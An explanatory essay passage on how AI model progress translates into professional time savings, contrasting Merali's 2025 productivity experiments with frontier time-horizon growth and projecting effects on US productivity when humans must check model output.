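In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025), Merali tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models reduced the time they needed by 8%. He attributed 56% of that gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest models, a year's growth in compute saves less than 5% of a professional's time, and a tenfold increase saves about 6.5%. By contrast, Ho and colleagues' conversion implied that a year of progress at the frontier makes a model's time horizon 7.6 times as long.

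These two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model with a longer horizon can take on work that earlier models couldn't finish. In Merali's experiments, a person remained responsible for every task and had to read the instructions, ask the model for help and judge its answers. A better model can shorten only part of the time such a task takes, as in Amdahl's calculation.

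The gains were also significantly larger when people used a model to analyse something than when the work required using tools over several steps. This fits other evidence from 2025, when models could reason well about material they were given but made more mistakes in long sequences of actions. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the difference may now be smaller.

Merali estimated that continued scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The gain would be far larger if all work took 8% less time each year. After ten years, each task would take 57% less time and output would be 2.3 times as high.

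Such an estimate could be too low if models become able to do tasks without a person. Suppose someone spends 40 minutes on a report with a model's help, including 20 minutes checking the model's work. Improvements in the model can reduce the other 20 minutes only gradually. Once the model is reliable enough that nobody needs to read the report before using it, the person saves all 40 minutes. Merali's experiments can't show how much compute that would take, because a person had to finish every task.
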